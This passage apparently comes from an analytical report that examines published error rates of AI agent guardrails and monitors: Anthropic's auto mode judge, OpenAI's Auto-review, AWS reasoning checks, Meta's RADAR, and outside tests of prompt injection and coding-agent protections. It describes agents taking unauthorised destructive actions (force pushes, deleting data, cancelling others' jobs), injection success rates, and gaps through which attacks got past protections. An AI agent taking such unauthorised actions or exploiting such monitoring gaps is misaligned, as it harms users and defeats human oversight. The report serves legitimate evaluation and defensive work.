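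Anthropic examined the misses and found that the judge usually identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to a force push. The company tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It describes the 17% as an improvement for users who had turned off all permission prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every command carefully.

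If one action in a thousand were dangerous and both rates held, then in every 100,000 actions the judge would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be correct.

### Paid testers against the judge

Whether a judge with these error rates is good enough depends partly on how well people do the same job. For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

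The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the danger, which is enough to fill in the full table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

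The testers had little at stake, because the code wasn't theirs and the environment was made for the study. A developer with a real production database might read prompts more carefully, but people who know they are being evaluated may also pay more attention than usual. The difference would remain even if this kind of error were fairly large. If real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 41%.

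The 89% is harder to apply to other work. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If the vendor chose from a list of 20, the result for auto mode covers only 20 different commands, however many testers took part. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action may be dangerous only because the user didn't authorize it. The experiment also gives no false-positive rate, which matters because a judge that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

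The experiment gives good evidence that a stream of routine prompts is weak protection. It doesn't compare auto mode with a careful reviewer who sees only a few important decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A 7 on the ten-point severity scale meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database.

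Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every level of severity it tested.

The sessions were not randomly assigned to manual approval or auto mode. Developers may keep manual approval for their most dangerous work, in which case manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both modes prevented it equally well. Users who choose auto mode may also differ in experience or in the tasks they give the agent.

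Comparing only flagged sessions can also mislead, because the software may flag manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions (1% × 6.3%) and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions (3% × 2.4%), making auto mode look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates.

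It doesn't publish the number of sessions either. With 200 sessions of each kind, the percentages would mean about 13 harmful sessions against 5, a difference that chance could explain (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.09). With several thousand of each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The model's grading errors could also make auto mode look better or worse than it is. If the model wrongly reported serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions, most of the 2.4% would be mistakes and the real difference would be wider.

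This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester experiment, in which a person and the judge assessed the same commands. Both results apply only to Claude Code. In an update dated October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The agent may do quite different work in those apps.

### What an approval rate measures

OpenAI's best-known figure for Auto-review is that it approved 99.1% of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues measured this on a sample of requests from the company's internal use in March 2026.

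This approval rate measures how often the reviewer interrupts work that a user would have let through. It would equal one minus the false-positive rate if every request users approved were harmless. But users do approve dangerous requests, as 910 of Anthropic's testers did. Approving those requests also raises the reviewer's approval rate, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

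Trębacz and colleagues also give an approval rate of 99.93% for all actions. This rate counts actions inside the sandbox as approved, although the reviewer never read them, so a company could raise it by loosening the sandbox without changing the reviewer. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests. The agent then found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times rather than three.

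Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that the payroll software company Gusto, a customer, found a denial in about 10% of its session records since mid-May. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the judge is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one denial, so false alarms alone could produce the figure. Gusto would have to check a sample of the denials to estimate how many were correct.

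Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is convenient for users, but it doesn't show that the guardrail is reliable, because an agent with no guardrail would work even longer without interruption.

### Recall on cases OpenAI wrote

Trębacz and colleagues measured safety with existing and synthetic tests because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so the result could be 28 of 31 (95% interval 75% to 97%) or 903 of 1,000 (88% to 92%).

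OpenAI's higher figure doesn't show that its reviewer is better than Anthropic's, which had 83% recall on real overeager actions, because the test cases differ too much. OpenAI wrote most of its dangerous actions for the test, while Anthropic collected 52 that its agents had attempted. The two reviewers also check different kinds of action.

The headline recall for prompt injection is 99.3% across three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside address. A footnote reports 90.2% recall across all categories, which also include destructive deletions and tampering with data. The overall miss rate is therefore 9.8%, 14 times the 0.7% rate for the three selected categories.

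Recall on the omitted categories must be below the overall figure of 90.2%, since that figure is an average. If they made up half of the cases, their recall would be about 81%, and if a quarter, about 63%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of these cases because they weren't serious enough, and that the company's researchers often agreed. If so, the labels need correcting. Someone who hasn't seen the reviewer's verdicts should do this, because people who know the verdicts may be too ready to accept them.

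The reviewer also caught 96.1% of the harmful runs in the hard part of the MonitoringBench test. A run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, even for the wrong reason. A reviewer that rejected 1% of actions at random would "catch" about 39% of runs with 50 reviewed actions. To show how much this matters, OpenAI would need to report how often the reviewer rejects at least one action in comparable harmless runs.

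### Tests that Anthropic paid for

Anthropic also hired two outside firms, which reduces the chance that the company tuned its guardrail to the test. The results still belong with the company figures because Anthropic commissioned the work and published them in its own announcement.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding runs. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the judge again, including on attacks it had not shared. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across the shared and unshared attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

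Only the attacks that Anthropic had not seen show whether the changes work on new cases. On those, the judge caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it originally missed 12% of these attacks too, it now misses about 7.8% (0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%). The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks that Anthropic studied. But the announcement doesn't give the number of attacks or the false-positive rate after the changes, and a judge can miss fewer attacks simply by blocking more. Anthropic also warns that the 7% doesn't describe ordinary use.

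Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic reports these success rates:

| Agent | Permission checks off | Permission checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

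The zero result is weak evidence that auto mode works, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. Anthropic lists three Claude models, so an average of 0.09% would mean auto mode had only about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts to prevent. For Codex, the checks were associated with a 69% drop in successful attacks, from about 137 to 42, although this includes the effect of the sandbox as well as the reviewer. The experiment is therefore more informative about OpenAI's guardrails than about Anthropic's.

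No successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the attempts are independent, the 95% upper limit for $n$ attempts without a success is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is about 0.4% for 720. But the ten attempts at one scenario may behave alike, since a model that resists an injection once will probably resist it again. If $\rho$ is the correlation between repeats of the same scenario, the effective number of attempts is

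$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1 + 9\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 1, the repeats add no information, so the limit from the 72 scenarios is about 4%. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, differences between tasks accounted for about 78% of the variance in scores. Those were ordinary tasks, but if the same proportion held here, the effective number of attempts would be about 90 and the limit about 3.3%.

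The figure for Codex is uncertain for the same reason. Its 42 successes could have come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, or from as few as five that worked nearly every time. The 95% interval is about 4% to 8% if the attempts are independent, and 2% to 14% if repeats of the same scenario give the same result.

The comparison between the companies has other limits. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser connection, which left out safeguards in the companies' own browser products. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at "high". The test also predates the newer version of Auto-review. The attacks were tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how auto mode would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

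### AWS's "up to 99%"

AWS advertises "up to 99%" accuracy for its Automated Reasoning feature, which compares a chatbot's answer with a company's written policy. *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), published when AWS released the feature in August 2025, gave the figure in its title but did not provide a test set or method. On August 6, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) described it as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". AWS repeated "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

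Three months after the launch, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) described how the system works. Language models first translate the policy into logical rules. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, a solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the policy. The system approves the answer as valid only if it does.

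A version of the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues reports a test with 563 questions and answers, each checked three times, for 1,689 decisions:

| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Incorrect or unsupported answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

The paper's main measure is "soundness", the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. The system made 10 wrong approvals, which gave it a soundness of 99.4%. It recognized only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its overall accuracy was 42.4%. If "accuracy at detecting correct responses" means the share of correct responses that the system detects, the result is 14.9%. The launch figure may refer to soundness, though the paper doesn't make that connection.

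Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - (\text{share of answers that are wrong}) \times (\text{share of wrong answers approved})$$

If a chatbot gives wrong answers 1% of the time, a check that approves everything has a soundness of 99%. In AWS's test, a third of the answers were wrong or unsupported, so its result is better than approving everything would achieve. But a customer can't interpret the percentage without knowing the share of wrong answers both in the test and from their own chatbot.

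An and colleagues argue that the low recall is acceptable because a wrong approval in finance or healthcare does more damage than a delay. An answer that fails the check can go to an employee, or back to the chatbot with an explanation so it can be revised. In a test on policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision by the chatbot raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The same check judged the revised answers, so the increase isn't an independent measure of their quality. The design is reasonable for high-stakes advice, as long as customers understand that the system will initially decline most correct answers.

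After people spent several hours revising the translated rules for one airline's refund policy, soundness rose from 96.8% to 100% and recall from 25% to 45.5%. The revised rules approved none of the 18 incorrect answers, but with so few answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%.

The test data are not public. An and colleagues acknowledge that their altered answers may not resemble real chatbot errors. The feature checks text, not tool calls, so it could detect that the shop's agent has misstated the refund policy, but it wouldn't stop the second $400 payment. According to AWS, it doesn't block text either, and only returns its findings for the developer's software to act on.

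### Six times as many projects

The claim that evaluation tools bring nearly six times more production success comes from *State of AI Agents* (2026), a report by Databricks, which sells data and AI software, including tools for evaluation and governance. The report used usage data from more than 20,000 Databricks customers, mostly from November 2024 to October 2025. It found that companies using evaluation tools "get nearly 6x more AI projects into production" and that companies using governance tools get 12 times more.

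Both figures compare numbers of projects. Chedal's *Evaluation-Led Agent Development*, citing another firm's summary of the report, describes the finding as "nearly 6× higher production success rates", but a success rate is a different measure. If one company gets 12 of 60 projects into production and another gets 2 of 4, the first has six times as many in production but a success rate of 20%, against 50% for the second.

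The relationship Databricks reports is a correlation, and it has obvious alternative explanations. Large companies have more projects and buy more tools. A team may also start using evaluation tools because its project is close to release. Databricks doesn't define a project or production, describe the comparison companies, or adjust for their size. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, noted that the data can't be statistically generalized to all businesses.

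### One-fiftieth of the incidents

Meta's figure comes from a fuller study, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). It describes RADAR, a system that can approve code changes, many of them written by AI agents, without a human reviewer. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them into Meta's code. Changes it reviewed had one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them one-third as often.

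Those changes were safer to begin with. RADAR excludes sensitive code, and a separate model scores most changes by how likely they are to cause an incident. A language model then reads the change and sends it to a person if it finds any sign of risk. Some automated sources also lose eligibility if they caused an incident in the previous 60 days.

The risk score alone could account for much of the difference. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then have 6 times the average incident rate (60/10) and the rest 0.44 times the average (40/90), so the rest would have about one-thirteenth the incident rate of the flagged group before anyone had reviewed either. RADAR's usual limits are stricter, admitting at most the lowest-scoring half of changes.

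Adams and colleagues say the comparison is "not a causal estimate". *RADAR at Meta*, an online guide for Codex users, first describes it as a comparison with "human-reviewed code", though it later mentions the selection. A reader who sees only the first description could conclude that automatic review is 50 times safer than human review.

Experts examined the incidents reported in the paper and seem, from a brief footnote, to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. A stronger test would take changes that RADAR is ready to approve, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare the incidents in the two groups.

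The paper also concludes that RADAR remained safe when Meta relaxed its risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile. But its incident ratio covers the whole period, with no separate figures for before and after the change. It reports no incident counts, and Meta hasn't released the underlying data. The paper's claim that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%" can't be right as written, because a duration can't fall by more than 100%.

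### Resolution rates in customer service

Companies that sell customer-service agents often advertise a resolution rate, commonly the share of conversations that end without an employee stepping in. The rate depends on what the seller counts. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 inquiries. Its agent handles 600, and 420 of those end without an employee stepping in. The resolution rate is 70% if the seller counts only the conversations the agent handled, but 42% if it counts all inquiries. If 60 of the 420 customers come back a week later with the same problem, the agent has resolved at most 36% of all inquiries.

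A conversation may also end because the customer got something they shouldn't have, so the shop's three $400 refunds would count as three resolutions. A useful resolution rate needs a stated denominator, a period for counting repeat contacts, and a check that the agent's actions were correct. Without these, a high rate shows that the agent saves employees' time but is weak evidence that it is reliable.

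### The status of each figure

| Figure | Measured by | Cases | Comparison | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% false positives | Anthropic | 10,000 calls by its staff's agents | None | Precise, but labelling method not stated |
| 17% misses | Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | First stage alone | Small sample, also used in design |
| 5.7% misses | Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic leaks | First stage alone | Synthetic cases |
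| 89% caught | Vendor hired by Anthropic | 1,053 planted commands | Testers caught 13.6% | Controlled experiment, no false-positive rate |
| 2.4% with serious harm | Anthropic, with a model grader | Flagged sessions, number not stated | 6.3% with manual approval | Correlation |
| Misses down from 12% to 7% | Apollo, hired by Anthropic | Synthetic attacks, number not stated | Judge before changes | Partly on attacks shared with Anthropic |
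| 0 of 720 attacks | Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic | 72 scenarios, ten times each | 0.09% without auto mode; 5.83% for Codex | Mostly measures the models |
| 99.1% approved | Trębacz and colleagues | Staff requests, number not stated | Users' own approvals | Friction |
| 90.3% recall | Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager actions, number not stated | None | Synthetic cases |
| 99.3% recall | Trębacz and colleagues | Three injection categories, number not stated | 90.2% on all categories | Selected categories |
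| "Up to 99%" accuracy | AWS | Not stated | None | No method published with the claim |
| 99.4% soundness | An and colleagues | 563 answers, three times each | Other checkers | Recall of 14.9% |
| Nearly 6 times more projects | Databricks | Usage data from its customers | Not defined | Correlation |
| One-fiftieth of incidents | Adams and colleagues | 535,290 code changes | Changes RADAR didn't review | Selected low-risk cases |

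Outsiders can't recompute these figures, because none of the companies released its test cases with the results. Some of the data contain private code, which is a good reason to withhold them, but the companies could still publish sample sizes, labelling rules and the number of errors. OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review, so other researchers can run that reviewer on their own cases.

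## Tests of deployed guardrails by outsiders

Researchers who can't see a company's data can still install its product, give it tasks and record what the guardrail lets through. The company doesn't choose the cases or decide what to publish. But outsiders often have to simulate a workplace or substitute another model, and the product may change before their paper appears.

### Auto mode on ambiguous requests

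Within weeks of Anthropic publishing its first error rates, Ji, Li and colleagues tested Claude Code's judge on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They wrote 32 prompts for each of four kinds of operations work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The 128 prompts vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many items it could match and how much damage a mistake would do. The most explicit resemble "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", while a vague one might say that a stale job "could use attention".

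Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran each prompt once in an isolated container with mock command-line tools and files listing the jobs, services and stored objects. In total, it attempted 253 state-changing actions.

The correct answers follow a fixed rule that the user has authorized only the items matching the stated ticket, owner and environment, and that an action affecting anything else is dangerous. Claude Opus labeled each action by this rule, and a person who independently checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44 (kappa 0.82). Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate by only 1.4 points, but if people disputed labels at the same rate throughout, about 30 of the 253 labels would be in doubt. The rule also involves some interpretation, since a few prompts say "the stale jobs" without "my" and the answer key still counts only the user's own jobs as authorized. That is a sensible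 default, though someone could read the request more broadly.

| Work | Dangerous actions allowed | Miss rate | Harmless actions blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 | 53.1% | 6 of 57 | 10.5% |
| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 | 92.9% | 1 of 4 | 25.0% |
| Deleting branches | 17 of 22 | 77.3% | 2 of 10 | 20.0% |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 | 75.0% | 13 of 40 | 32.5% |
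| All | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate runs from 73.8% to 87.4%. (For service restarts, the paper gives a false-positive rate of 29.5%, which divides the 13 blocked actions by all 44 actions instead of the 40 harmless ones.)

Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) never reached the judge because they were file edits inside the project, which Claude Code allows without review. Of these edits, 51 were dangerous. Among the 160 actions the judge reviewed, it missed 64 of 91 dangerous ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 harmless ones (31.9%). It blocked about three in ten of each kind, so on these cases its verdict was almost no help in telling whether the user had authorized the action.

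A likely reason is that the judge doesn't receive tool outputs, where an agent would usually learn who owns a job. Ji and colleagues suspect that the judge reacts to the size of an operation instead, flagging a batch deletion but allowing a single wrong one. The miss rate was 94.4% for prompts with one named target and 77.6% for the broadest requests. The published intervals for these rates overlap (83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%), although the paper says they don't, and the trend is weak within each kind of work. There is clearer evidence that the judge became stricter when the target was a production system or other high-impact environment. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

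The unreviewed edits partly reflect how the researchers built the test. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or objects, and the test counted removing an entry as deleting the object. In most companies, editing a local list wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage, although it might where a team manages its servers through configuration files. Most of the misses involved deleting stored files. Excluding those deletions, the judge still missed 35 of the 56 dangerous actions it reviewed, or 62.5%.

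Auto mode also made little difference to how many of the 128 tasks the agent completed safely. The total was 38 with permission checks off and 42 with auto mode on, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Turning protections on and off

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (October 2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested nine kinds of protection in six coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot, using product versions collected by the end of August. They wrote or adapted 23 coding tasks and planted misleading instructions in the files, tools or services that the agent would encounter. Code then checked whether the agent had done its job and whether the attack had taken effect. They ran each task ten times under each setting, for 2,500 runs in total.

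All six products ran on the same model, GLM-5.2, instead of the companies' own. This makes the products easier to compare and gives the guardrails something to stop. Recent Claude models rarely attempted anything that needed stopping in the tests that Anthropic commissioned. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) also had few such attempts. Its enforced gate denied requests in only 5 of 90 steps, all by one of the four agents tested, and the study reached no verdict. Because the six products ran on GLM-5.2, their attack rates don't describe the risk to someone running Claude Code with a Claude model.

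The table shows the share of possible attack effects that occurred with each protection off and then on. The last column gives the share of checks on the legitimate task that passed, across all products that allowed the comparison.

| Protection | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Task checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of permission requests | 100% → 43% | 97% → 82% | 87% → 2% | 95% → 77% |
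| Network isolation | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 0% | 91% → 66% |
| List of permitted commands | 100% → 23% | 95% → 80% | 100% → 42% | 99% → 98% |
| List of forbidden commands | 40% → 5% | 10%, always on | 40% → 0% | 95% → 100% |
| Limits on outside tools | 82% → 67% | 100% → 48% | 90% → 67% | 73% → 74% |
| Limits on file locations | 98% → 98% | 100% → 0% | 90%, always on | 82% → 82% |
| Read-only mode | 15% → 0% | 5% → 0% | 15% → 5% | 70% → 36% |
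| Treating the project as untrusted | 67% → 50% | 90% → 50% | 67% → 50% | 100% → 80% |

These percentages are based on few distinct attacks. For example, the 43% for Claude Code is 26 of 60 checks, which cover six possible effects in ten runs each. The ninth protection, a filter for prompt injections, allowed a comparison only in gptme, an open-source agent, where successful attack checks fell from 16 to 14 of 60.

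In the first row, a Qwen model answered the permission requests in every product, so the results don't test Anthropic's or OpenAI's judge. Because the reviewer was the same, the gap between Codex at 82% and Copilot at 2% probably reflects which actions each product sent for review. Copilot's lower rate came with a drop in the share of task checks it passed, from 93% to 61%, while Codex's share fell by less than one point.

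Network isolation was the most reliable protection, but it also blocked legitimate work. In one task the agent had to install a package from the internet, and the same installation sent data to the attacker. Network isolation caused 162 task checks to fail, 161 of which required the network. Read-only mode caused 367 to fail, which was almost inevitable because 347 of them required the agent to save a change.

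Protections with the same name can also behave very differently. Codex enforces its limits on file locations through the operating system, and these limits stopped all 40 attack effects. With the corresponding setting in Claude Code, only one effect failed, and it had also failed without the setting. Zhu and colleagues found that some attacks succeeded because of gaps in coverage, where an agent could reach a forbidden operation by a route that the protections did not block.

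The researchers also checked 40 coding agents for ten protections each, which gives 400 combinations. They confirmed that the protection exists in 205, but in 109 of those it is off until the user turns it on. They couldn't determine whether it exists in another 112, including more than half of the combinations for closed-source products.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) examines OpenAI's automatic permission review in Codex as part of a study of privilege escalation, in which an agent gains permissions it shouldn't have. Neither Zhu and colleagues' experiments nor the other outside tests described here measure AWS's filter or Microsoft's cloud guardrails. Copilot's results can't substitute for such tests, because Copilot is a coding agent with different controls.

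### What restrictions cost on ordinary work

Most coding tasks contain no attack, so restrictions mainly hinder them. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, August 2026) measured this effect on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The study tested 12 combinations of model and harness three times on each task. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code 2.1.206, or 2.1.220 for Opus 5, and OpenAI's ran in Codex. The study didn't measure whether the restrictions prevent harm.

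The operating system imposed the restrictions, not the products' own guardrails. At the first level the agent had full administrator rights, and at the second it ran as an ordinary user. The strictest level also limited network access mainly to a list of 205 domains and made most of the file system read-only.

The strictest level lowered the success rate of all 12 combinations and raised their costs by at least 16%. Grok 4.5 in its own harness had the smallest drop in success rate, 7.1 percentage points, but the largest rise in cost, 167%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, 18.3 points, and its cost rose by only 21%.

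Seven of the 89 tasks could not be solved under the strictest restrictions. On the other 82, average success was 72.5% without restrictions, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% at the strictest level. About three-quarters of the loss came from removing administrator rights. The network and file limits together lowered success by only another 1.8 points, perhaps because an agent could often find what it needed on a permitted site.

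Agents rarely gave up when the system blocked them. Most of the additional failures were runs that reached the time limit or ended with a wrong solution. On one task, which the researchers ran 100 times at each of two levels, the success rate stayed at 84% but the median cost nearly tripled, mainly because the agent rebuilt missing tools another way. The agent received only ordinary system errors, which didn't indicate that a policy was responsible. Claude Code and Codex return a reason with a denial, which might avoid some of this wasted work, but the researchers didn't test that.

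Before running an agent, a company can predict much of the drop in success that a proposed policy would cause by checking which reference solutions in its eval suite still work under that policy. For 50 tasks, the benchmark's reference solution still worked at the strictest level, and the agents' success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. For 32 others, the researchers had to write a different solution that complied with the policy, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The researchers describe their results as specific to this benchmark, and their employer, Accomplish AI, paid for the study.

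### Why auto mode's miss rates differ

The published miss rates for auto mode range from below 6% to 81%:

| Test | Dangerous cases | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, synthetic leaks, March | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4%, on separate calls |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions, March | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, on separate calls |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions, April | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
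| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only, April | 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic's vendor, planted commands, August | 1,053 | 11% | Not given |
| Apollo for Anthropic, synthetic attacks, August | Not given | 12%, then 7% after changes | Not given |

Unreviewed file edits explain only about 11 of the 64 points between 17% and 81%. Anthropic's 17% covers only actions the judge reviewed, so it is better compared with 70.3%.

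The choice of cases probably matters most. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's because Anthropic measured accidental overreach in ordinary work, while their own test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. That is fair, although Anthropic's 52 cases include only overreach that somebody noticed. If an agent cancels a colleague's job whose name is almost identical to that of the user's job, people may overlook the mistake for the same reason the judge does. The miss rate in real use could therefore be higher than 17%, but the stress test can't show by how much, because nobody knows how often real requests resemble its prompts.

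The tests also differ in what makes an action dangerous. Anthropic's vendor used commands that looked clearly dangerous, whereas many commands in the stress test were routine and were dangerous only because of who owned the target. *Ajar* (2026), which recorded auto mode's verdicts inside Claude Code, shows how much the user's request matters. Auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the instruction to make the call was in the user's message instead of the system prompt. The miss rate for those calls would be 100% if a tester labelled them dangerous from their text alone, but zero if the tester treated the user's message as authorization.

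The same command can be safe in one project and harmful in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a build command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command reads. In the paper's test of harm hidden inside a project's tools, 35.3% to 94.1% of dangerous tasks ended in harm under six existing systems, including auto mode. The rate was 7.8% under the paper's own system, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and then has a model judge the effects. Wu and colleagues replaced the model behind auto mode's judge with GPT-5.6 Luna, so these results are weak evidence about Anthropic's own judge. But even a better model couldn't tell the two projects apart if it received the same input for both. Codex's reviewer can open the relevant files before it decides, which should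 help when the files are readable and the reviewer opens them.

Changes to the product can't explain much of the gap between March and April, but changes made after Apollo's first round of tests may have helped lower the miss rates in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team customers, while *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, so more users are now exposed to it. The 81% figure applies to the early version. Ji and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can run the same 128 prompts on a newer version. Separating the causes would require running one version on all of these test sets, with one definition of a dangerous action.

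### Attacks outside a fixed set

In August 2026, the security researcher Rehberger reported that an attack outside the commissioned test set had succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode in three of five runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Rehberger cautioned that his samples were small, and the 95% interval for the attack's success rate is 23% to 88%.

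His result is consistent with the zero successes in 720 attempts that Anthropic published for the same model, Opus 5. The upper limits on the success rate calculated from those attempts apply only to similar attacks. An attacker can try many different attacks and repeat one that works, so their success rate may be far above the average for any fixed set.

A fixed set of attacks is still useful for comparing versions and checking that an old weakness hasn't returned. To find new weaknesses, a company needs testers who study the current guardrail and change their approach after each failed attack. The company can then add their successful attacks to the fixed set, just as it turns a customer's complaint into a regression test.

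Crosley concludes from the response to Rehberger's report that developers should not depend on auto mode for security. Anthropic likewise recommends fixed deny rules where a user needs a firm guarantee, and human review for high-stakes production changes. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, cutting off Claude Code's network access stopped all 40 attack effects measured for that protection, though the model itself had resisted none of them. The loss of network access also lowered the share of task checks that Claude Code passed from 94% to 65%.

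## Surveys and field reports from working deployments

Surveys, usage logs and companies' accounts of what went wrong provide evidence about which protections companies run and whether people read the approval requests they receive. Tests like those of Zhu and colleagues measure only what a protection stops when a researcher plants the attack.

### Short runs with a person nearby

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the interviews and on 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot, all of which they call "deployed". Six of the 20 interview cases were pilots. Every survey question was optional, so the headline percentages describe different groups of respondents.

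| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Uses people to check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Uses a model to check it | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Uses coded rules to check it | 42% | 31 survey answers |
| Retrieves confidential or sensitive data | 69% | 29 survey answers |
| Has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviews |
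| Follows a structured workflow | 80% | 20 interviews |

The 74% is 23 of 31 answers. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from 57% to 86%. Respondents could choose several methods, so the answers show only how many teams use human evaluation at all, not whether they depend "primarily" on it, as the paper's summary states. Of the 16 respondents who used a model for evaluation, 12 also used people.

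The 74% figure also doesn't separate two kinds of "evaluation". At some companies, experts write test cases and grade the answers before release, which is part of an eval. At others, engineers decide whether to carry out a repair that the agent has just recommended, which is a guardrail on a live action.

The 15 teams without a benchmark, a curated set of tasks with expected answers, relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Test-first development in the form that Anthropic recommends was therefore uncommon among the interviewed teams. They had practical reasons. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling data, and another customizes its agent so heavily for each client that one test set wouldn't suit them all. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns of some mistakes only when a payment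 fails or a patient has to wait.

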